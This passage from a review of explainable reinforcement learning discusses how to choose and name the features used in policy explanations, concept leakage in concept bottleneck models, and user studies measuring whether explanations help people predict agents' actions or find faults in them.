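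Engineers can check for this problem by repeating the search with other thresholds. In this example, any threshold between 0.8 and 1.4 metres gives the first explanation, and any between 1.4 and 2.5 metres gives the second. Outside these ranges, no combination of the two predicates fits all six states. Repeating the search shows how much the explanation depends on the threshold, but not which explanation is right. To find that out, the engineers could test the robot in the hall with a simulated person half a metre away.

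*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) treats the choice of categories as part of producing an explanation. Its framework includes techniques to define, extend and refine the predicates that divide up an agent's data, and it evaluates explanations by how well they represent the data and the task. For the six states above, the true explanation and the false one both fit the data perfectly, so checking against the data alone may not be enough.

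The simplest way to make a vague feature clear is to state its threshold. For example, "I stop when a person is within 1 metre" is hard to misunderstand. This works less well for features with long definitions, such as "nearby" in the traffic data.

### How a feature can carry more than its name conveys

Detectors often output a probability instead of true or false. An output of 0.7 for "person near" is supposed to mean that the detector is 70% sure, but a reader could take it to mean that the person is fairly near. The first reading is about uncertainty and the second is about vagueness, a distinction that Sun and colleagues make. A robot that cannot see under a table is uncertain whether a toy car is there, even though "under the table" is not vague.

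A probability can also contain information that has nothing to do with the feature's name, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the robot should slow down for adults and stop for children, but its only feature is "person near". The table shows 100 encounters.

| Who is near | Encounters | Detector's output | Rounded output | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0.1 | false | keep going |
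| An adult | 40 | 0.9 | true | slow down |
| A child | 10 | 0.7 | true | stop |

A policy that receives the unrounded output can take the best action all 100 times by stopping at 0.7 and slowing down at 0.9. If it receives only true or false, it cannot distinguish adults from children, so its best option is to slow down for everyone, which is right 90 times.

The explanation "I stopped because a person was near" wrongly suggests that, under the first policy, the robot would stop for an adult too. The policy distinguishes children from adults although neither is on the feature list, so the probability works like a residual channel with a familiar name. Testing the detector's accuracy would not reveal this, because its rounded output is always right.

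Training can produce such a code. Debole and colleagues describe several ways to train a concept bottleneck model, which is a classifier that first computes feature values and then predicts from those values alone. One way is to train both parts together and minimise

$$\text{error on the task} + \frac{\lambda}{k} \times \text{total error on the features}$$

where k is the number of features and λ sets how much errors on the features count. The error on a feature that is truly present is −ln(output), so it is 0.105 for an output of 0.9 and 0.357 for an output of 0.7. With one feature and λ = 0.1, lowering the output for children from 0.9 to 0.7 adds only about 0.025 to the total. Training will favour the lower output if it reduces the error on the task by more than that.

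Training the detector first removes this incentive, but its output may still be lower for children, perhaps because they are smaller and harder to detect. A policy that learns from these outputs can use the difference. Training the policy on correct true-or-false values instead prevents it from learning to do so.

There are several ways to look for leakage:

- Round the outputs and see whether the policy's performance drops. Here it falls from 100 correct actions to 90.
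- Check whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that a feature is present in about 70% of the states where the output is 0.7. In this example, someone is near in all of those states, so the output cannot be an honest measure of how sure the detector is.
- Try to predict other facts from the output. If someone is near, always guessing "adult" is right 80% of the time, while a guess based on the detector's output is right every time.

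The last check is related to what Debole and colleagues call disentanglement, which concerns how much unwanted information features encode about each other. They point out that more accurate features are not always better disentangled, so they measure accuracy and disentanglement separately, along with calibration.

None of these checks is conclusive. A calibrated output can still leak information, for example if the detector correctly gives lower confidence for people standing in doorways and the policy learns to treat doorways differently. Rounding can also discard useful information, because a robot may have good reason to slow down when the estimated probability that the way is clear is only 60%.

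The unrounded scores that may have helped Pong agents play better with imperfect detectors would be an example of leakage in agents.

### Classifiers that work with meaningless names

Most of the direct evidence on leakage comes from image classifiers. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report that earlier studies had documented it, including cases where randomly chosen features happened to match patterns in the numbers a network uses to represent images. In their own experiment, they gave some classifiers random strings of letters as features and others terms from Roman law. Both kinds of classifier were still more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories.

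The reason is a matter of algebra. In many recent concept bottleneck models, the feature values are weighted sums of the numbers that represent the image, and the final prediction is based on weighted sums of the feature values. If z stands for the image's numbers, W₁ for the first set of weights and W₂ for the second, then

$$W_2\,(W_1 z) = (W_2 W_1)\,z$$

Computing features and then predicting a category from them is equivalent to predicting the category directly from the input. For example, suppose an image is represented by the numbers 3 and 1, and its category depends only on the first. One model computes their sum and difference, 4 and 2, which are labelled "striped" and "furry". Averaging these gives back the 3. Another model computes twice the first number plus the second, which is 7, and the sum, which is 4, and these are labelled with two terms from Roman law. Subtracting the 4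 from the 7 also gives back the 3. The labels don't affect the prediction, as long as the feature values preserve the information required to make it.

Tapli and colleagues change the model to compute its features with two sets of weighted sums, setting any negative results of the first to zero before computing the second. The steps then no longer reduce to one, and the researchers report that accuracy now reflects how relevant the features are. This removes the shortcut, but the feature values are still unrounded numbers, so they could carry extra information, as the child detector does.

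They also propose testing the feature list before training. A vision-language model scores how well each feature's name fits an image. The method converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low if a few features stand out. With three features, shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57 bits, while three equal shares have 1.58 bits. A second version first averages the scores over all images of a category, because a feature can be visible in an image but unrelated to the category.

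Low entropy shows that the names pick out particular images, but not that they pick out the right ones. If the vision-language model consistently confused "striped" with "spotted", the two shares would swap places and the entropy would stay the same. The test can therefore reject an irrelevant list, but the names still need to be compared with people's labels.

Restricting a classifier to named features usually lowers its accuracy. To make up for this, Tapli and colleagues train the last step to imitate an unrestricted classifier, rejecting the alternative of adding a residual. The feature values are fixed before this training, so it cannot add information to them, but the last step can still learn to use any extra information they contain.

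Not all agents have this algebraic problem. SCoBots, for instance, choose actions with a decision tree rather than a weighted sum. A decision tree can also make leakage visible. If the tree stops the robot when the probability of "person near" is between 0.5 and 0.8, but only slows the robot above 0.8, a reader can see that the policy is using the probability for something other than whether a person is near.

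Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare relevant feature lists with irrelevant ones. This test would also be useful for agents, but only in tasks hard enough for the features to matter. The Go agent still won 98% of its games when it received the same input at every turn, so it would do well with any list. Researchers should therefore first measure how well an agent plays when its features never change.

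### Leaving out what does not matter

*Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies* (Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki, 2019) presents a method for wording explanations of robot policies. The method leaves out parts of the state that are irrelevant to the action and avoids explanations that use ambiguous terms or that would change if the state were slightly different. Racca's dissertation, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), which includes the paper, describes the method as model-agnostic, meaning it does not depend on how the policy works internally. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that the method finds the relevant parts of the state by sampling the policy.

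The robot in the corridor shows why sampling can help. Suppose the robot has stopped for someone 0.6 metres away, with its battery at 60%. An engineer can ask the policy what it would do if one thing were different:

| Change | What the policy does | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at 20% | stops | the battery is irrelevant here |
| Hall instead of corridor | stops | the corridor is irrelevant here |
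| Person 0.65 m away | stops | a small error in the distance does not matter |
| Person 1.5 m away | keeps going | the distance is relevant |

The explanation should therefore mention only the distance. The change from corridor to hall also exposes the mistake in the explanation based on the 2-metre threshold, because it tests a situation missing from the records.

If the person had been 0.98 metres away, a measurement error of 5 centimetres could have changed the action. "A person was near" would then be a fragile explanation, and people might also disagree about whether 0.98 metres counts as near. "The person was just inside the 1-metre limit" would be more informative.

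Changing one thing at a time can miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the behavior. If the robot stops when a person is near or its battery is low, and both are true, then changing only one has no effect. An engineer would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing combinations of changes solves this, but there are far more combinations to try than single changes.

Sampling the policy doesn't test the detectors either. If the "person near" detector also responds to radiators, changing the feature's value still changes the action, so the feature looks relevant even though the explanation is false.

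The researchers also studied how the explanations affected people's understanding of the robot's policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that they used participants' perceived understanding as a proxy for the robot's transparency. Perceived understanding is weak evidence on whether people read the words correctly. Someone who thinks "near" means 2 metres will feel they understand "I stop when a person is near" just as well as someone who knows it means 1 metre. Asking both whether the robot would stop for a person 1.5 metres away would reveal the difference.

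### Checking names from experts, users and networks

Experts can define a feature exactly, but they can't control how others read its name. Before using a name, they could show readers some states on either side of the threshold and ask which ones the name describes. If most readers call 1.5 metres "near" but that distance falls outside the detector's threshold, it is better to change the name than the threshold. Moving the threshold would match the readers' usage, but it could produce a worse explanation, as the corridor example shows.

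People who supply their own features know what they mean by the words, but have difficulty teaching that meaning to a detector through examples. For a feature that depends on a single quantity, this can be quick. If a person calls 0.5 metres near and 2 metres not near, each question about the midpoint halves the range in which the boundary can lie, so four questions shrink it from 1.5 metres to less than 10 centimetres. Features that depend on a whole scene take far more work. PRESCA, the system that learned to recognise when an agent was in a storage area, needed about 300 answers.

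People may answer differently from one day to the next about states near a feature's boundary. Engineers can measure this by asking about some states twice, and can test the detector on answers held back from training. A detector that matches one person's usage perfectly can still mislead another reader, so a feature list that several people share needs the same reading test as one chosen by an expert.

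Features found inside a network have no meaning for a reader until someone names them. Ahmed and colleagues tested the features' names on new attempts, and they fixed every constant in the naming rule before they looked at any results. Fixing the constants first matters because a sparse autoencoder offers thousands of features. Researchers who lowered the required precision from 90% to 80% after seeing the results could easily produce more names, some of which would fit only by chance.

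A name that passes can still be vague. The researchers' code defines "gripper closing next" exactly, but a reader cannot tell from the name how soon "next" is. Learned features therefore need printed definitions as much as expert-chosen ones do.

When a detector does not measure what its name describes, definitions and consistent wording help little, and somebody has to compare its output with human labels. Debole and colleagues cite evidence that concept bottleneck models trained without such labels can learn features completely different from what people mean by their names. If labels are expensive, it makes sense to collect them mainly for states near a feature's boundary and states where changing the feature would change the agent's action, because errors there are most likely to make an explanation false.

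## Whether people understand agents better with these explanations

A feature list can be complete and minimal and still produce explanations that help nobody. Researchers have to test this on people, and their studies measure different outcomes:

- preference, or whether people like an explanation and feel that they understand the agent
- prediction, or whether they can tell what the agent will do next
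- fault-finding, or whether they notice that something is wrong with the agent and can say what

People can like an explanation and use it to predict an agent's decisions, yet still misdiagnose a fault. For the robot that docks when its battery is low, the explanation "It docks because it is evening" is short and plausible, so people may well like it. Anyone who believes it can also predict 90 of the 100 recorded decisions. But if the battery gauge breaks and always reads "charged", the robot will stop docking and run flat, and someone who relies on this explanation will check its clock instead of the gauge.

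It is easy to test whether people can predict an agent's actions, because the test only requires some states and the actions the policy takes in them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such tests may have little practical relevance. Researchers also can't use them to evaluate explanations that mention the agent's next action, since those would give away the answer.

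### Learning to play from explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two user studies with graduate students on a system that explains why a suggested plan is worse than the agent's. In the study of preference, each student saw two explanations. One used a feature, for example by naming a missing precondition. The other gave only the failed action and the state where it failed or, for costly plans, the cost of each step. The explanation with features was rated more useful by 19 of the 20 students who saw failed plans and 16 of the 20 who saw costly ones. Students also rated how complete their chosen explanation was, averaging only 3.47 out of 5 for failed plans and 3.21 for costly ones.

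In the other study, students played the version of Sokoban in which a switch must be on before a box can move. Whenever they tried an impossible action, the game restarted and showed an explanation. One group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw a saliency map that highlighted an area including the switch.

| Explanation | Students | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
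| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

This is good evidence that a sentence can convey a rule faster than a highlighted picture. But the students were learning the game's rules, and nobody asked them to predict what an agent would do or find faults in it. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 60 responses because those students did not report looking at the explanation, which may have made the groups less comparable.

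*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) also measured how well people play. It requires every concept to relate to the agent's goal, so in chess "king safety" would qualify but "knight in A4" would not. Experts wrote the concepts and the sentences that express them, and a neural network learned to pick the right sentence for each move. Participants played three scored games, saw a well-trained agent's moves with one kind of explanation, and then played three more.

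One study used the game Connect 4, where players try to line up four tokens, and divided 75 people into five groups. One group got no explanation, one learned only which move the agent would make, and one also saw the values of the possible moves. The other two read explanations such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance", with concepts assigned either by expert-written rules or by the network. Scores improved more with the network's explanations than in any of the three groups without concepts. The improvement was similar with the experts' rules, although the network picked the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time. With an average of 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the network's explanations and those from the experts' rules.

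Concepts alone were not enough in Lunar Lander, where 105 people took part in seven groups. A typical explanation gave four reasons for firing one engine, and much the same reasons came up at every step. Das and colleagues therefore tried two ways of shortening the explanations. One kept only the concepts that mattered at that moment, so it mentioned the distance from the centre only when the lander had drifted too far. The other merged repeated explanations into one, such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". People improved significantly more with explanations shortened in both ways than with full concept explanations or no explanation. This supports selecting features separately for each decision, although people set the thresholds by hand in this study.

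Both results are harder to interpret because Das and colleagues calculated the scores with the reward functions used to train the agents, which reward the same things that the concepts describe. In Lunar Lander, they had taken the concepts from the reward function. Participants may therefore have improved because they learned from the explanations what earned points, without understanding the agent any better.

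### Predicting the next action

Liu and colleagues directly tested how well people could predict an agent's actions using CAPS, which labels a graph of the agent's behaviour with predicates. They showed 163 online workers a moment from Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. The workers first chose the node of the graph they thought matched the picture. After learning the right answer, they chose the action they expected the agent to take next.

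| Explanation | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Liu and colleagues report 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method in their abstract, but 70% and 16% in their detailed results. CAPS has a large advantage in both cases.

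The 3% in the first row is far below what people would get by guessing randomly among the car's three actions. Liu and colleagues chose this task because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive. Most people would expect the car to accelerate towards the goal, so they do worse than chance until something corrects that expectation. An explanation can help less when the agent behaves as people expect.

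The study also tested labels rather than the choice of features. Only the CAPS graph had descriptions in words, and everyone who saw one saw the same predicates. The study therefore shows that people can use a graph with readable labels, but not whether other predicates would have worked better or worse.

In a second study, students used CAPS graphs to answer questions about two agents, then asked "what if" questions of their own and rated their confidence again. For Mountain Car, 21 of 44 students became more confident and 8 became less confident. For a simple grid world, 15 of 51 became more confident and 10 became less confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because in 17 of the 18 cases where it fell, the student had predicted the agent's action correctly. Nearly all the students predicted correctly, but every group saw the graphs, so it is unclear how much the graphs contributed.

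Explanations for several agents at once can also help people answer questions about what will happen. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered better and gave higher ratings with its explanations than with those from an earlier method, in tasks that included a search-and-rescue scenario with four agents. The researchers think this is because their explanations distinguish certain features from uncertain ones. But the earlier method also left out how the agents depend on each other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that distinction.

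### When a shorter explanation is not easier

Minimal explanations are supposed to be easier to read. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested one way of shortening explanations. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every part of a maze. A contrastive explanation gave the action only where it differed from that of a character called Alice, and elsewhere indicated that the agent did the same as her. Participants had memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if the way was blocked.

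Each participant predicted actions with both kinds of explanation. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 86% | 80% | neither | complete |
| large | small | 84% | 92% | neither | neither |
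| small | large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| large | large | 90% | 80% | complete | neither |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The second row is the most relevant to minimality, because the contrastive tree had about half as many endpoints but people took about as long to use it. They had to remember Alice's rule and apply it themselves, and the size of the tree doesn't include that work. A short list of features could have the same problem if each feature needs a long definition.

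These results apply to explanations of a whole policy. Sreedharan and colleagues' explanations also compare two options, but they concern a single plan the person has just suggested, so the person has less to remember.

The policies came from randomly generated rules instead of trained agents, and every tree matched its policy in at least 99% of the states tested. People's mistakes therefore came almost entirely from misreading the trees, which used only position and whether each direction was blocked. Narayanan and colleagues also excluded 36 of the 87 participants because they could not answer the practice questions correctly within two attempts. Even trees this accurate, built from simple features, were too hard for about four in ten participants, at least with the short training they received.

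### Showing states instead of naming features

Some researchers think people learn more from seeing well-chosen states than from reading rules about features. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) presents SSX, a method that finds such states automatically. SSX groups states that the policy tends to move between, regardless of which actions it takes in them. It then picks the states through which the policy leaves each group, and these serve as intermediate goals.

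SSX first finds the most likely path between every pair of states. It gives each possible step a length of −log p, where p is the probability that the policy makes that step, so that the shortest path is the most likely one. For example, two steps with a probability of 0.5 each have a total length of 1.39. A direct step with a probability of 0.2 has a length of 1.61, so the two-step path is shorter and more likely.

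The method then represents each state s as a list of numbers, so that states connected by likely paths are close together, and chooses the groups Φ that minimise

$$\sum_{\Phi}\sum_{s \in \Phi}\left[(s-c_\Phi)^2-\eta\,C(s,\Phi)\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance from a state to the centre of its group, as in the K-means algorithm. In the second term, C(s, Φ) counts the most likely paths that start elsewhere in the group, pass through s and end outside the group. The constant η weights this count.

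Suppose a room has five cells, one of them a doorway, and there are ten cells outside. Every path from the other four cells to the outside passes through the doorway, so its path count is 4 × 10 = 40. A corner that no path crosses has a count of 0. SSX selects states that have high counts and are far from each other, so it would choose the doorway. In a maze of four rooms, it recovered the rooms almost exactly and chose their doors, without being given definitions of either. In larger games, it considers only states within a few moves of the current one.

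In the user study, participants had to recognise the goals of two agents playing a small version of Pacman. One agent had learned to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants saw ten explanations from SSX and ten from a decision tree, and answered "eat", "hunt" or "unclear" for each. To make the tree easier to read, the researchers also drew boards that showed where each rule allowed Pacman, the ghost and the pill to be.

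Luss and colleagues had 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, after removing five probable duplicates. Participants recognised the goal significantly more often with SSX than with the tree, and they rated SSX higher. They called fewer than 5% of SSX's explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the tree's.

This result supports showing states, but the tree's rules used poor features. They described where the pieces could be, whereas a rule such as "moves towards the ghost when the ghost is edible" might have made the hunter easy to recognise. The task also had only two possible answers, and people can know that an agent hunts ghosts without knowing which way it will turn next.

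People still need features when an explanation shows them states. To understand one of the examples, a reader has to notice that some squares have changed colour because Pacman has eaten the food there. Readers decide for themselves which differences between the boards matter, and they may disagree.

Describing an agent's next action can tell people even less about its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing. They were right 28.7% of the time with a description of the agent's best action and 22.5% with SARFA, a kind of saliency map. Guessing would give about 25%. People chose survival 144 times but losing a life only 86 times, and the researchers suspect that they were reluctant to believe an agent would try to lose.

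### Summaries written by a language model

Language models can interpret an agent's behaviour for the reader. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 attempts by each of several agents in small grid worlds and turned them into text, from which GPT-4 Turbo summarised each agent's behaviour. According to one summary, an agent followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects. This was consistent with the very short range of sight the researchers had given it.

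The method still depends on a captioner, the program that turns each state and action into words. The researchers wrote its rules by hand and refined them by trial and error. The captioner's vocabulary works as a feature list, because the language model can find patterns only in what the captions include. If the captions left out the colour of a key, the summary could not report that an agent picks up only red keys.

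Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points on average, and the experts agreed with 82% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. This shows that the summaries mostly describe what an informed viewer can see. It is weaker evidence that they explain why an agent behaves as it does, because the experts also had to infer this from the videos.

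In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to videos of important moments chosen by an older method, HIGHLIGHTS. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds on any of the three questions, although people who read the text were significantly more confident on the question about the short-sighted agent.

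Some participants said they liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model received only captions, actions and rewards, so any reason in the text was the model's interpretation. Admoni and colleagues suggest adding a clip of the behaviour to each statement, so that readers could at least check whether the agent behaves that way.

### Finding faults

None of the studies in the table set participants the task of finding a fault.

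| Study | Preference or confidence | Next action | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedharan and colleagues | yes | no | participants' own play |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | yes | finding the right node |
| Das and colleagues | no | no | participants' own play |
| Narayanan and colleagues | perceived difficulty | yes | response time |
| Luss and colleagues | yes | no | recognising the agent's goal |
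| Admoni and colleagues | yes | no | recognising the agent |

Explanations that use named features can reveal faults in an agent, as when Delfosse and colleagues discovered that their Pong agent was following the opponent's paddle. But they had built the system and knew how the game should work. Other people may accept the same explanation without seeing anything wrong.

Two recent studies ask participants to find a fault. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), an agent gathers ingredients and uses devices to complete a recipe, and sometimes fails. Participants try to identify which features of the agent's surroundings caused the failure, 37 with explanations and 33 without. The researchers measure satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately, so they don't judge an explanation successful just because people like it.

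*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares two ways of examining a driving agent for faults. People either watch a fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary or use ASQ-IT, a tool that lets them ask for clips of particular behaviour. ASQ-IT suits fault-finding because someone who suspects a problem can look for more examples of it. But people can only ask about behaviour they think of, which is also a weakness of feature lists supplied by users.

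### Comparing an expert's list with an automatic one

No published study seems to give people both an expert's feature list and an automatically chosen one for the same agent and measure which helps them more. The iTRACE paper did not evaluate interpretability directly, and Raman and colleagues tested Decision-Relevant Selection with simulated corrections instead of people. Das and colleagues compared experts' labels with a network's, but the experts and the network used the same list of concepts.

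The closest comparison is in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Its 29 participants predict an agent's next move and choose between explanations written by a language model, filled into a template or written by a human expert. The expert's and the language model's explanations can differ in wording as well as in the features they mention, so the study cannot separate the effects of wording and features. Participants also predict each move first without an explanation and then with one, so some of any improvement could come from thinking about the move a second time.

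A study comparing feature lists would have to keep everything else the same. Decision-Relevant Selection normally trains a new agent for each list, so participants would be judging different agents. Researchers could instead use one trained agent and fit a separate decision tree to its behaviour for each list. The lists would need the same number of features, equally accurate detectors and the same style of wording. Researchers would also need lists from several experts, because a single expert might be unusually good or bad at choosing features.

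Another group should see states without named features. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which experts predict an agent's plan in a strategy game either from causal models or by looking back at earlier states.

Some agents should have a planted fault, such as following the opponent's paddle, and the experts who write the lists must not know about it. Others should be sound, so that people cannot do well by calling every agent faulty. The prediction questions should include states in which the usual correlations do not hold, such as a charged battery in the evening, because in other states people can answer well from a list that contains only a proxy. Participants should rate the explanations only after these tasks, and the researchers should report the ratings separately.

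Such a study would have to be large. If 70% of people find the fault with one list and 80% with another, the study needs about 290 people per list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.
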